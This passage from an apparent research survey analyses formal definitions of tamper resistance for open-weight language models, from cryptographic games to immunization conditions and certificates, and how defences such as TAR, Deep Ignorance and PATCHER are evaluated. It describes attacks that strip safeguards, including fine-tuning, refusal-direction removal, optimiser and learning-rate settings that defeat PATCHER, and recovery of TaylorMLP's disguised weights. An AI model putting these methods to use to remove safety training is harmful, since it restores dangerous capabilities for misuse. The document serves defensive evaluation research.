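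To exclude every stored answer, the size limit s would have to be so small that it also excluded real attackers, whose training software alone would far exceed it. Bernstein and Lange note that people have written operating systems that fill several gigabytes, so a small size limit doesn't describe what humans can build. The developer could leave public software out of the limit and count only what attackers add to it, but someone would then have to specify what was public at the time.

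The storage limit works better combined with random training. The limit rules out storing a copy of the whole model, and the randomness makes stored changes much less useful. An attacker could still recompute the refusal direction for each new model. But that attack takes little compute and people use it in practice, so a claim of tamper resistance should fail if it doesn't cover it.

A size limit isn't enough if preparation is unlimited, because a short program can do a great deal of computation before it prints anything. For example, the code for training a model is tiny compared with the model. Bernstein and Lange therefore propose a two-stage definition. A small program B prints the attack program A, both have limits on the computational resources they use, and the insecurity of the system is the highest success rate that any such pair can reach.

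For a published model, B represents everything the attacker does in advance. The capable weights are too long to fit inside B, and any compute B uses to produce them counts toward the attacker's limit. Setting that limit below the retraining ceiling rules out training them from scratch, and the data budget has to cover the training text.

This is close to what the developer wants to claim, but it only works if the stored answer is long. Bernstein and Lange face the same restriction with hash functions. Their definition seems to give collision resistance a clear meaning for fingerprints of about a megabyte or more, but they leave the problem open for 512-bit fingerprints, because a small program can store a short collision. Similarly, a size limit might exclude the stored knowledge of a whole scientific field but allow the 8 kilobytes that undo refusal training. There seems to be no proof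 of how few bits it takes to restore a given capability, so a developer can't be sure that a limit of, say, one megabyte excludes every stored answer.

### Counting only attacks that someone knows

The other option is to make a claim only about attacks that people know, not about all possible attackers. Rogaway does this for hash functions by changing what the theorems state. A typical theorem states that if an effective attack on a protocol exists, then an effective way to find collisions in its hash function also exists. This is empty, because a way to find collisions exists anyway. In Rogaway's version, the proof gives an explicit procedure for turning an attack on the protocol into a way to find collisions, so nobody can know how to break the protocol without also knowing how to find collisions.

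Bernstein and Lange object that Rogaway never defines "explicitly given". If it means that the procedure appears somewhere in the proof, someone could write an absurdly long proof that goes through every pair of inputs from 0 to 2^256 and, for each pair, gives a program that prints it in case the two collide. At least one pair must collide, so the proof is valid, but it would be equally valid for a protocol that anyone can break. Putting the procedure in the theorem avoids this problem but also excludes some standard security proofs that build many procedures.

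A developer who wanted to borrow Rogaway's approach would need a reduction that turns any method of restoring the capability into a solution to some hard problem. Safeguards built into ordinary weights don't seem to have one yet. Without it, the developer can only claim that, as of a certain date, nobody is known to have an attack within the budget. Anyone can refute this by demonstrating such an attack, so public challenges are useful. The developer must also assume that its own copy of the unprotected weights never leaks, since a thief would already have the capability.

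### Who pays for the first attack

People routinely use stored answers on model-sharing sites. One person pays for the compute, finds the data and uploads the modified model, and everyone else just downloads it. On a 100-megabit connection, 16 gigabytes takes about 21 minutes. Similarly, in 2017, researchers in Amsterdam and at Google used about 2^63 SHA-1 computations to find a collision, which anyone can now copy from the web.

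*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a count of these shared models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. The search used 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, covered everything published by 15 prolific uploaders, and found 17,727 candidates. After GPT-5 sorted them, 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards remained: 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies (which are easier to run on ordinary computers), 547 merged models and 178 datasets. A separate search of GitHub, where programmers share code, found 1,643 projects that build in such a model, recommend one or use one by default.

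Other counts are smaller. In the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covered 8,608 repositories and tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified models did (19.2% on average). The three counts used different methods, so they don't show how fast the number is growing. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a clearer trend for abliterated models alone, which grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

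These are counts of repositories, and many repositories contain versions of the same model. Most of the modifications probably only removed refusals. The counts are good evidence that people share modified models, but not that anyone has restored knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data.

Once the first attacker has released a modified model, everyone else can simply download it, whether the original safeguard was strong or weak. Only the first attacker's work depends on what the developer did, so a claim of tamper resistance should state how much work that is. Bernstein and Lange make a similar case for counting the work of finding an attack. They ask why anyone should worry more about an attack that takes 2^60 steps to run and 2^300 to find than about one that takes 2^70 steps to run and no effort to find. They also argue that ignoring the work of finding an attack isn't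 cautious, because it can lead users with limited resources to choose the weaker system. Similarly, a developer who assumed that every safeguard was worthless would have no reason to pay for data filtering.

The claim should state the first attacker's full cost, even if many people benefit, because someone has to be willing to pay all of it. If restoring a capability cost $1 million and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost per downloader would be only $100, but someone would still have to pay the $1 million. At present the full cost is often tiny. Casper estimates that the best defences added after training withstand a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of fine-tuning, which would take one chip a few minutes on the 8-billion-parameter model.

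The developer therefore has to set the budget for the best-equipped person who might share the result, even if most people who want to misuse the model have far less. A safeguard that stops 99 of 100 attackers may not protect anyone for long if the hundredth uploads a modified copy. People who restore a model's knowledge of weapons might keep the modified copy private, for fear of prosecution or to preserve their advantage. Then each attacker would have to defeat the safeguard separately, and it would offer more protection.

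Sharing also complicates the baseline. If someone breaks the safeguard and uploads the result, and the baseline attacker can download that copy, the advantage drops to zero and the broken release counts as tamper-resistant by definition. The baseline therefore has to exclude models derived from the release. The attacker's starting materials also need a cut-off, so that everything except what was public the day before the release counts against the attacker's budget.

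## Formal definitions published so far

The published definitions of tamper resistance are narrower than the game described earlier. Most avoid the stored-answer problem by restricting what the attacker may do, or by setting a goal that a program written in advance can't reach, such as finding a random key. The oldest come from cryptography, where tampering usually meant interfering with a chip.

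### Tamper-proof devices and non-malleable codes

*Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security* (Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, 2004) considers an attacker who can change the secret key sk in a device, such as a smart card that signs payments, but can't read it. The attacker may choose any efficiently computable function f, replace the key with f(sk), and see what the device outputs. The device has algorithmic tamper-proof security if this doesn't help the attacker break the scheme, for example by forging a signature.

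The goal is impossible in this general form. The attacker sets the first bit of the key to 0 and asks for a signature. If the signature is valid, the bit was already 0. If it isn't, the bit was 1, and the attacker sets it back. Repeating this for each bit recovers a 256-bit key with at most 512 changes.

A device that destroys itself when it finds an invalid key can still leak information about the key. The attacker can choose a tampering function f that leaves the key alone if its first bit is 0 and otherwise replaces it with a different valid key. The key is valid either way, so the device keeps running, and its output reveals the bit. Gennaro and colleagues therefore also had a trusted party sign the key, and put that party's public key in a part of the device that the attacker can't alter.

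Neither measure works for open weights. The attacker can read the whole file, keep spare copies and delete any code that checks for changes.

Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs introduced a related idea in 2010, the non-malleable code, which protects a stored message by encoding it. *Non-Malleable Codes from the Wire-Tap Channel* (2011) restates their definition. Someone encodes a message s, the attacker applies a function f to the encoded version, and someone decodes the result:

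output = Dec(f(Enc(s)))

The code is non-malleable for a family F of functions if every f in F has a probability distribution D_f, independent of s, that predicts the output. A value drawn from D_f can be a message, an error symbol or the word "same", which is replaced by the original s. For every s, the prediction and the real output must have almost the same distribution.

So tampering either leaves the message s intact or produces something unrelated to it. An attacker who can turn any s into s + 1 has broken the code, but one who overwrites the encoded message with an encoding of the number 7 hasn't, because the result is 7 whatever s was. Like a baseline, this definition deals with stored answers by giving the attacker no credit for a result that didn't need the original.

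No code can prevent that if F contains every function. The encoding and decoding methods are public, so the attacker can pick the function that decodes the message, adds 1 and encodes the result. An attacker with a model's weights can do much the same: load the model, fine-tune it and save it again.

Cryptographers get around this by restricting F. Cheraghchi and Guruswami (2013), in *Capacity of Non-Malleable Codes*, prove that non-malleable codes exist for any fixed family of up to 2^(2^(αn)) functions, where n is the number of bits in the encoded message and α is any number below 1. The message can fill a share of those bits close to 1 − α, so at α = 0.5 the encoding roughly doubles its length. With n = 10 and α = 0.5, such a family would have 2^32 functions, while the number of all functions from 10 bits to 10 bits is 2^10240. (The theorem concerns large n, so these figures only give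 an idea of the gap.)

Another restriction, closer to an attack budget, limits the size of the tampering circuit (roughly the number of basic operations it performs). Faust, Mukherjee and colleagues (2014) show that no efficient code withstands all efficient tampering, but that for any circuit size fixed in advance, some efficient code withstands every function computed by a circuit of that size.

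This kind of guarantee requires that decoding, changing and re-encoding the message take more than s operations, because otherwise the attacker could do it within the budget. If a developer protected a model this way against the 500-step fine-tuning attack described earlier, decoding and encoding would need more computation than the attack, which takes about twelve minutes on an H100 chip. An honest user would have to decode the model every time they loaded it from the protected file, while an attacker could decode it once and keep the unprotected copy.

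These definitions specify precisely what the attacker may do and how closely the outcome must match the ideal. But they assume that the attacker can't read and run the secret, and they don't model capabilities that someone might restore.

### Games for hiding the weights

Yang's group, whose security games were described earlier, use the same cryptographic methods to define a scheme for a developer who wants people to run a model without learning its original weights. The scheme has five algorithms. Train turns a dataset D into weights W, and Run uses W to answer inputs. KGen makes a secret key and a public key, Release uses the secret key to turn W into a disguised version W′, and Run′ uses W′ and the public key to answer inputs. The scheme is correct if the answer from Run′ always matches the answer from Run to within a small tolerance.

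The weight-recovery game goes as follows:

1. The developer trains W on D and generates the keys.
2. The developer publishes W′ and the public key.
3. The attacker, who doesn't have D, outputs a set of weights W*.
4. The attacker wins if W* equals W up to a small tolerance.

An attacker's advantage is its probability of winning. A scheme is (D, ε)-weight-recovery-secure if every efficient attacker has an advantage of at most ε, where ε is negligible.

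Yang and colleagues consider this a weak property, because an attacker can do harm without recovering the exact weights. It is mostly useful for showing that a scheme is insecure. They define two stronger games:

- Efficient inference: the attacker receives W′ and a random input, and must produce the answer that Run′ would give while spending less computation than Run′ does.
- Indistinguishability: the attacker sees two different sets of weights trained on the same data, and a W′ made from one of them, and must work out which one. The advantage is 2 × |Pr[right answer] − 1/2|, so guessing scores 0.

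The paper proves by reduction that a scheme secure in either of these games is also secure against weight recovery. In the indistinguishability game, an attacker who can recover the weights names the first candidate if the recovered weights match it and the second otherwise. If recovery works 60% of the time, this attacker is right 60% of the time when the first candidate was used and always right when the second was. That averages 80%, an advantage of 0.6, the same as in the recovery game. In the efficient-inference game, the attacker recovers the weights and runs the model normally. This works only if recovery plus one normal run takes much less computation than one run of the disguised model.

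Yang and colleagues then test a scheme called TaylorMLP. Certain layers of a language model multiply weights by the output of a fixed curve called the activation function. TaylorMLP approximates the curve with a polynomial and publishes each weight multiplied by the polynomial's coefficients, instead of the weight alone. This deliberately makes the model up to eight times slower, to discourage heavy unauthorised use. Its designers also claimed that fine-tuning the released version was infeasible.

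The flaw is that each weight appears in several of the published numbers. Dividing one of these numbers by another cancels the weight and leaves an equation with one unknown, and solving it gives the weight as well. On six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the attack recovered at least 99.76% of the disguised weights to within 1%. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics chip and cost an estimated $0.22.

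The paper concludes that TaylorMLP also fails the two stronger games. For efficient inference, that conclusion depends on the cost condition, because ten minutes of recovery could take more compute than producing one short answer with the disguised model. This matters little in practice, since the attacker recovers the weights once and can then answer any number of questions at full speed.

An attacker can always win the weight-recovery game against an ordinary open-weight release. The developer publishes W, so the attacker can simply return W and win with an advantage of 1, however well the developer has removed dangerous knowledge.

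A scheme could also be secure under all three games while the disguised model still gives dangerous answers, because correctness requires it to answer as the original does, including on the forbidden topic. Under the recovery game, restoring a missing capability by fine-tuning doesn't count as a successful attack, since the resulting weights would differ from any the developer had kept. These games concern the secrecy of the weights, and other schemes with that aim, such as OML, also depend on a secret that the owner keeps.

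The games do avoid the stored-answer problem. Training is random, so a program written beforehand can't contain the particular weights the developer will produce.

However, "negligible" doesn't fit a scheme of fixed size, because it describes how fast an amount shrinks as the security parameter grows. If the size of the model fixes that parameter, ε is a single number, and no single number is negligible. If an attacker recovers the weights of one 13-billion-parameter model with probability 0.001, the condition is neither met nor violated. "Efficient" has the same problem when it means polynomial time. A developer could fix this by stating numbers, for instance that no attacker using at most 2^60 operations succeeds with probability above 2^-20. The definitions already include ε, and the two stronger ones also include a term for the amount of computation.

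### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper from Rosati's group, bases its definition on the attacker's training budget. The attacker has a model's weights and enough harmful data, but not enough compute to train a model from scratch. A model is immunized if it meets four conditions. In the formulas below, M is the original model, M* is the immunized one, and the number in square brackets is the number of training steps applied. The function f measures harmfulness, g measures general ability, and φ is the highest harmfulness the defender will accept.

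- Resistance can be strong or weak. Strong resistance means that f(M*[t]) ≤ φ for every t in T, the attacker's budget of steps. Weak resistance means that the attacker needs at least some number of steps to push f above φ, and the defender tries to make that number as large as possible.
- Stability means that g(M*[0]) ≈ g(M[0]), so the immunized model is about as good at harmless tasks as the original.
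- Generalisation means that a defence built with one set of harmful examples also resists attacks that use a different set. The second set may come from the same domain or, in the harder version, from another one.
- Trainability means that M* can learn a harmless task about as well as M in a similar number of steps.

The paper treats trainability as optional, because a model that can't learn anything new still resists harmful fine-tuning. But without it, even well-meaning users would have a reason to remove the defence. The game described earlier doesn't require trainability, so a developer could win it with a model that nobody can adapt to a new task. A developer who advertises open weights as something to build on should probably add that requirement.

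Strong resistance is harder to interpret because the paper describes it as protection against an unlimited number of steps, but the formula covers only the steps in T, defined elsewhere as the attacker's compute budget. If T is finite, strong resistance is weak resistance that lasts for the whole budget. If T is infinite, probably no useful model qualifies, given Casper and colleagues' view that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard.

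The conditions specify more about the release than the weight-release games do, but less about the attack. They cover only supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker trains on example prompts and answers. They leave out reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights, even though the threat model lets the attacker change the model's architecture and the loss function. They use the number of steps as a proxy for compute, set no limit on the amount of data, and don't include a probability of success.

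Another gap is that stability applies only before the attack. An attack with a very high learning rate could wreck the model, push its harmfulness score over φ, and still count as a success under the formula. The game's usefulness threshold u excludes such cases.

The defender chooses φ, so a lax choice could make a weak defence look good. The paper suggests setting φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. An easier standard would require only that the defended model be less harmful after the attack than an undefended one. The paper says meeting this standard shouldn't count as a real defence, though it may be a useful research goal on difficult datasets.

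*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) gives a narrower definition, covering only attackers who freeze the model and train a linear classifier on its internal features (linear probing). For an immunized model, this must be harder on the harmful task than training the same classifier directly on the raw inputs, which serve as the baseline. The model must also leave other tasks easy to learn and keep its original performance.

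But an attacker who has the raw inputs can always ignore the model and use those instead. So the released features can't make the task harder, even when using them would be worse than nothing. This is a small-scale case of the retraining ceiling described earlier.

The paper measures difficulty with the condition number, which is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. For example, if an attacker adjusts x and y to lower the loss ½(1000x² + y²), the condition number is 1,000. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, is usually slow when this number is large.

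The number of updates an attacker needs depends on the starting point and the target loss. At x = y = 1, the loss is 500.5. With a step size of 1/1000, one update from there moves x to 0 and cuts the loss to about 0.5. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,150 updates in total. If the defender's threshold is a loss of 1, the defence fails after one update, even though the condition number is large.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) criticizes the earlier work, arguing that a large condition number doesn't prevent quick progress on the harmful task if the loss is steep near the released weights. Its revised definition therefore covers steepness as well as curvature, and its method is meant to put the released model on a plateau, where the harmful-task loss is nearly flat.

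### Hitting time and certificates

Rosati and colleagues (2026) make the number of steps precise. An attack A specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser, the step size and how the attacker samples the data. Starting from released weights θ, its hitting time is

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t at which the average loss after t updates is at most ε

The loss is measured on the attacker's dataset and averaged over the randomness in the attack. Here ε is a loss, not an advantage. If the average loss never reaches ε, the hitting time is infinite. The attack in the example above has a hitting time of 1 for ε = 1 and about 1,150 for ε = 0.05.

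A certificate is a proved lower bound on the hitting time, calculated from some measurable property γ of the released weights:

B(γ(θ)) ≤ the infimum of τ(θ; A) over all attacks A in a stated family

The bound must hold for every release and every attack dataset in a stated class. Because updates are counted in whole numbers, the infimum is the smallest hitting time in the family, which is that of the fastest attack.

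A certificate is attack-relative if it covers a single attack and robust if it covers a family of several. Suppose three attacks need 300, 90 and 25 updates to succeed. An attack-relative certificate for the slowest could be as high as 300, but a robust certificate for all three can't exceed 25. Adding a fourth attack to the family can only lower this limit or leave it unchanged. A certificate of 300 updates against one attack may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a certificate of 25 against a large family, and a certificate means little unless it specifies which attacks it covers.

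A family of attacks of this kind excludes the program that simply outputs a stored model. It can include different optimisers, step sizes and reparameterisations, but it is still a list of permitted methods, much like F, the family of allowed tampering functions in the definition of non-malleable codes.

Rosati and colleagues count updates because their proofs track how the weights change from one update to the next. A certificate about compute would also have to specify the amount of text per update and the compute used in any preparation.

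Counting updates can also understate the computation an attack needs. Newton's method, which uses the full curvature of the loss to choose each step, would solve the example above in one update. The 2024 immunization paper recommends it as a test for defences whose guarantees assume gradient-based attacks. But for a model with 8 billion parameters, the full table of curvatures has 6.4 × 10^19 entries, more than any attacker could store. A family that included this method might therefore have a hitting time of 1 because of an attack nobody could run.

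The average loss also hides lucky runs. Suppose an attack brings the loss to 0 in one run out of ten and leaves it at 3 in the others. The average is 2.7, so with a threshold of 1 the hitting time is infinite. But an attacker can restart until one run succeeds. A developer who used this definition would need to add a probability, for instance by counting the updates needed to reach the threshold in at least 1% of runs.

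A certificate based on a randomly trained release involves a similar choice, because it can hold for every training run, on average, or with a stated probability. Rosati and colleagues ask for the certificate to specify which.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the attacker has restored the capability. In the group's test of a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, an attacker who first reparameterised the weights reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions after 293 updates, but only 54.0% on held-out questions. With a pass mark of 60%, the attack would succeed on the training questions and fail on the held-out ones. The full game avoids this ambiguity because the referee tests the model on fresh questions.

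### Unlearning as a guessing game

Cryptographers' guessing games carry over most directly to unlearning for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their records and the company must remove their influence from its model. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, define a game with a hidden bit:

1. The referee splits a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set. The forget and test sets are the same size.
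2. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then applies an unlearning method to remove the forget set.
3. The attacker receives the model and a source of examples. Depending on the hidden bit, the examples come from the forget set or from the test set, which the model never saw.
4. The attacker guesses which set they came from.

The advantage is the difference between how often the attacker answers 1 in the two cases, averaged over all possible splits. The quality of the unlearning method is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can reach.

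The averaging removes a bias that affects simpler tests. Suppose an attacker always answers 1 on seeing record a and 0 on seeing record b, regardless of the model. If a is in the forget set and b is in the test set, the attacker seems to detect the forgotten data perfectly. If the records are swapped, the attacker is wrong every time, so its average advantage is zero. Tu and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that a model retrained from scratch without the forget set gives every attacker an advantage of exactly zero, which makes retraining the ideal that every other method has to match.

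They also connect the game to certified removal, which requires that for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ, and vice versa. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 11%. The attacker's advantage against any method that meets this requirement has a proved upper limit.

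For a dangerous capability, though, retraining without the data is only a starting point. Data filtering already does this, and an attacker with suitable text can teach the filtered model the missing subject. The game doesn't measure whether the attacker can do so. The attacker may run any efficient computation on the model, including fine-tuning, but is scored only on guessing where examples came from.

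An experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows that a model can meet one of the two goals without meeting the other. They measured how many training steps the tiny language model from their reparameterisation test needed to reach a target level on a task. A model that had learned the task and then gone through unlearning needed 252 steps on average, while one that had never trained on the task needed 75. The second model is ideal by the standard of the guessing game because it never trained on the data, but it was easier to teach. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because there were only three runs of each kind and the second model was also worse at the tasks it was supposed to retain.

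One could adapt the game by changing the attacker's goal from guessing to restoring the capability within a fixed budget. The baseline would be the attacker's chance of doing the same with a model retrained without the data:

advantage = Pr[restored from the unlearned model] − Pr[restored from the retrained model]

An advantage of zero would mean that unlearning left no shortcut that retraining would have removed. The capability could still be easy to restore, so the developer would have to publish both probabilities, as in the full game.

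### What each definition specifies

None of the definitions limits compute, data and outside queries together. The table lists what each one specifies instead.

| Definition | Limits on the attacker | How the attacker wins | Usefulness of the release | Probability and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tamper-proof security (Gennaro and colleagues) | Efficient changes to a key the attacker can't read | Breaks the scheme that uses the key | The device works for its owner | Taken from the scheme's own definition |
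| Non-malleable codes (*Non-Malleable Codes from the Wire-Tap Channel*) | Functions in a fixed family F | Turns the message into a related one | An unchanged message decodes correctly | Output compared with a distribution that ignores the message |
| Weight-release games (Yang and colleagues) | Efficient algorithms, with a cost limit in two of the three games | Recovers the weights, runs the model more cheaply, or identifies the original weights | Same answers as the original model | Advantage of at most ε; guessing baseline in one game |
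| Immunization conditions (*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*) | A number of supervised fine-tuning steps | Harmfulness above φ | Stability, and optionally trainability | Neither |
| Immunization against linear probing (*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*) | Training a linear classifier by gradient descent | Learns the harmful task as easily as from raw inputs | Good performance on the original task; other tasks stay easy | No probability; raw inputs are the baseline |
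| Hitting time and certificates (Rosati and colleagues) | Updates by attacks in a stated family | Average loss at or below a threshold | Optional limit on lost usefulness | Average over the attack's randomness; no baseline |
| Unlearning game (Tu and colleagues) | Efficient algorithms | Distinguishes forgotten data from unseen data | Measured separately | Advantage, which is zero for a retrained model |

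## How tamper-resistance papers set the attacker's budget

Papers that propose a defence rarely use definitions like these. The researchers pick some attacks, run them on the defended model and report how well the defence held up, so in practice the attacker's budget is whatever those attacks used. To interpret such a result as a security claim, one has to specify which attacks it covers, on which model, and what counted as a successful attack.

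### Two early defences

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues wanted to increase the compute, data and talent needed to adapt a public model to a harmful task. They used meta-learning, which means training a model to respond in a chosen way to later training. During training, a simulated attacker tries to teach a copy of the model the harmful task, and the defender adjusts the original so that such attempts work poorly. Their small experiment used a BERT-style model, which fills in missing words instead of writing text. The method largely stopped the model from learning to identify people's gender but didn't hurt its ability to identify their profession.

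The security claim covers one small model, one pair of tasks and the fine-tuning attacks in the experiment. A budget of compute, data and queries has no entry for "talent", which probably shows up as compute used for searching. For example, a novice may need thirty runs to find a working learning rate that an expert chooses on the first attempt.

*Representation Noising* (2024), from Rosati's group, tries to remove the harmful information instead of making it hard to relearn. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), its training objective has three parts. One weakens the model's ability to predict harmful text, another preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and the third pushes its internal activations on harmful text towards random noise.

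The group varied the attacker's learning rate and number of harmful examples. They reported that the defence also worked on kinds of harm it had not trained on, as long as the examples came from the same distribution as the attack data. So the claim is roughly that fine-tuning on harmful text from that distribution, at the tested learning rates and dataset sizes, did not bring the harmful behaviour back. It does not cover an attacker who collects text from somewhere else. The number of harmful examples used to build the defence had a major effect on its quality, and training on the same examples several times seemed to make it worse.

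### TAR trains against a bounded attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues assume a "compute-bounded adversary" with full access to the weights, and give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. Their method, TAR, includes this adversary in training.

It starts from an ordinary safeguard that makes the model's activations on forbidden text point in random directions. On its own this safeguard is weak. The model scores 27.3% on WMDP's biology questions, close to guessing, but 61.6% on average after fine-tuning attacks. TAR then runs 750 rounds of the following loop to make the safeguard last:

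1. Copy the current weights and pick one of six simulated attackers, which combine three choices of training text with two learning rates.
2. Fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as the attacker would.
3. At regular points along the way, show the copy some forbidden text that the attacker did not train on, and calculate which change to its weights would make its predictions less certain.
4. Add up these changes and apply them to the original weights, not to the copy.
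5. In the same update, train the original on harmless text and penalise it if its activations drift away from those of the starting model.
6. Delete the copy and begin the next round from the updated weights.

Step 4 is a shortcut. An exact calculation would trace how every starting weight affected the outcome of 64 updates, which is too expensive with billions of weights. TAR assumes that a change that helps at the attacked weights will also help at the original ones. In symbols, the defender minimises

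λ_TR × (average tamper-resistance loss after a simulated attack) + λ_retain × (loss on harmless text)

For biosecurity, λ_TR is 4 and λ_retain is 1. When both were set to 1, the model kept more of its general knowledge (62.5% instead of 54.7%) but scored higher on the forbidden questions after attacks (39.9% instead of 35.2%).

Step 3 differs from the 2022 method, which pushed the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa's group tried that, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. TAR instead maximises entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability. This kept the attacker's loss high. In one 1,000-step attack the loss never fell below 7, whereas an attack on a model protected by LLMU, an older unlearning method, succeeded in under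 20 steps.

The defence therefore depends on the attack budget used in training. Tamirisa's group tried simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and longer attacks produced longer plateaus. Training against 64 steps gave protection well beyond 64, but it took a lot of computation. At one 64-step attack per round, 750 rounds take 48,000 simulated steps, as many as 96 real attacks of 500 steps, though the defender only has to do this once.

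Tamirisa's group ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity version, each three times for 500 steps. The attacks also varied in the training text and how much of it they used per step. On average, the attacked model scored 35.2% on the forbidden questions. An undefended model scored 70.5%, and models with one of four other safeguards scored between 61% and 66% after the same attacks. The chemistry and cybersecurity versions scored 27.1% and 28.6%, close to guessing.

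TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After five attacks using 541 harmful conversations, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against TAR and 14.7% against ordinary Llama.

The biosecurity result is an average over attacks, but a real attacker would use the best one. If 24 attacks left the model at 30% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be about 33%, and the safeguard would be broken. TAR held up less well against some of the attacks, so the average supports the claim that a typical attack from the list fails, but not that every attack does.

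The 26 test attacks also resemble the attacks simulated in training. Only two used a text collection that TAR had not seen, and none used a learning rate above 4 × 10^-5, the highest in the simulated attacks. Another attack, which mixes harmless and forbidden text, broke earlier versions of TAR, so the group added a version of it to the training loop. The average score after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The change was sensible, but that attack is no longer an independent test.

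The first version of the paper, in 2024, claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, and the abstract now says hundreds. Outside researchers found that the results of longer attacks changed with the order of the training examples. The original tests missed this because a software library replaced the group's random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks used only orders that had already appeared when the defense was trained. The original claim therefore assumed, without saying so, that the attacker would use an order the defender had already seen.

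### Deep Ignorance measures without simulating

Data filtering does not simulate an attacker during training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models only afterward, so the method is not tuned to a particular number of attack steps. They reported substantial resistance to attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The step count is rounded, since their strongest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, or about 9,300 steps at 16 passages of 2,048 tokens per step.

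The claim is that fine-tuning filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on up to 305 million tokens from one collection of 24,453 documents did not easily restore the missing knowledge. "Substantial" is not a precise threshold, so a developer who wanted to rely on the result would have to choose a threshold T and report the budget at which the model first reached it. The claim also doesn't cover an attacker who reparameterises the weights first.

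### PATCHER and longer simulated attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence for refusals that tries to reduce the compute needed to simulate long attacks. TAR runs a new attack for every update to the defended model. PATCHER runs one 300-step attack, records how far it moved each weight, and reuses this "attack vector" for the next 1,000 updates. In each update, the defender trains the model to give safe answers both with and without the vector added to its weights. Over 15 rounds, the simulated attacks total 4,500 steps, less than a tenth of TAR's 48,000, and each step also uses less text.

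The paper includes a proof of why longer simulated attacks should help. Let T_train be the length of the simulated attack, T_test the length of the real one and η the learning rate. The relative error in the direction of the defender's updates is at most about

η × (M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train))

where M₋ and M₊ measure how sharply the attacker's and defender's losses curve, and G limits how large the attacker's gradients are relative to the defender's. Making the simulated attack as long as the real one removes the second term. The first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack. The proof also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one. Since it only concerns how well the defender's training step is aimed, it gives no lower bound on the number of steps an attacker needs.

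In the default test, the attacker fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 10^-5, using 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. This mixture fits an attacker who hides harmful examples in an ordinary dataset, perhaps to get past a company's checks, but someone who already has the weights has no reason to mix in harmless data.

Another model, Qwen3-Max, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. On three sets of harmful requests, PATCHER gave harmful answers 18% to 27% of the time, compared with 39% to 59% for a model with ordinary safety training. Counting answers that scored 4 as harmful too raised PATCHER's average from about 21% to 36.7%.

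The choice of judge mattered even more. Averaged over the three sets, PATCHER scored 21% and ordinary safety training 51% when Qwen3-Max was the judge, a reduction of about 59%. With four other judges, the ordinary model scored between 13.5% and 21.6% and PATCHER between 10.2% and 16.9%. PATCHER still scored lower, but the reduction was only 22% to 27%. Anyone making a claim about PATCHER therefore has to specify the judge as well as the attack.

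The researchers also looked for settings that defeated their own defence. Using the RMSProp optimiser raised the overall rate of harmful answers to 44.9%, a different training loss raised it above 40%, and training a small add-on at a learning rate of 5 × 10^-5 raised it above 60%. The headline result, an average over five runs, therefore holds for one attack recipe but not for all attacks of 2,000 steps.

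### What a training step leaves out

All these papers give budgets in steps, so comparing them means working out how much text each step contained. A default TAR attack takes 500 steps of 64 passages. Two of TAR's three biology collections use passages of about 256 tokens. If the third does too, the attack and the strongest *Deep Ignorance* attack convert as follows, using the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

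TAR: 500 × 64 × 256 ≈ 8.2 million tokens

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 2^58

*Deep Ignorance*: 305 million tokens

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 2^63

The *Deep Ignorance* attack uses about 19 times as many steps as TAR's, 37 times as many tokens and 32 times as many FLOP. PATCHER's default attack has four times as many steps as TAR's, but each step uses only four examples, for a total of 8,000. These examples would have to average more than 1,000 tokens to match TAR's 8.2 million. They are maths problems and short conversations, which are probably much shorter than that, so PATCHER's attack probably uses fewer tokens than TAR's.

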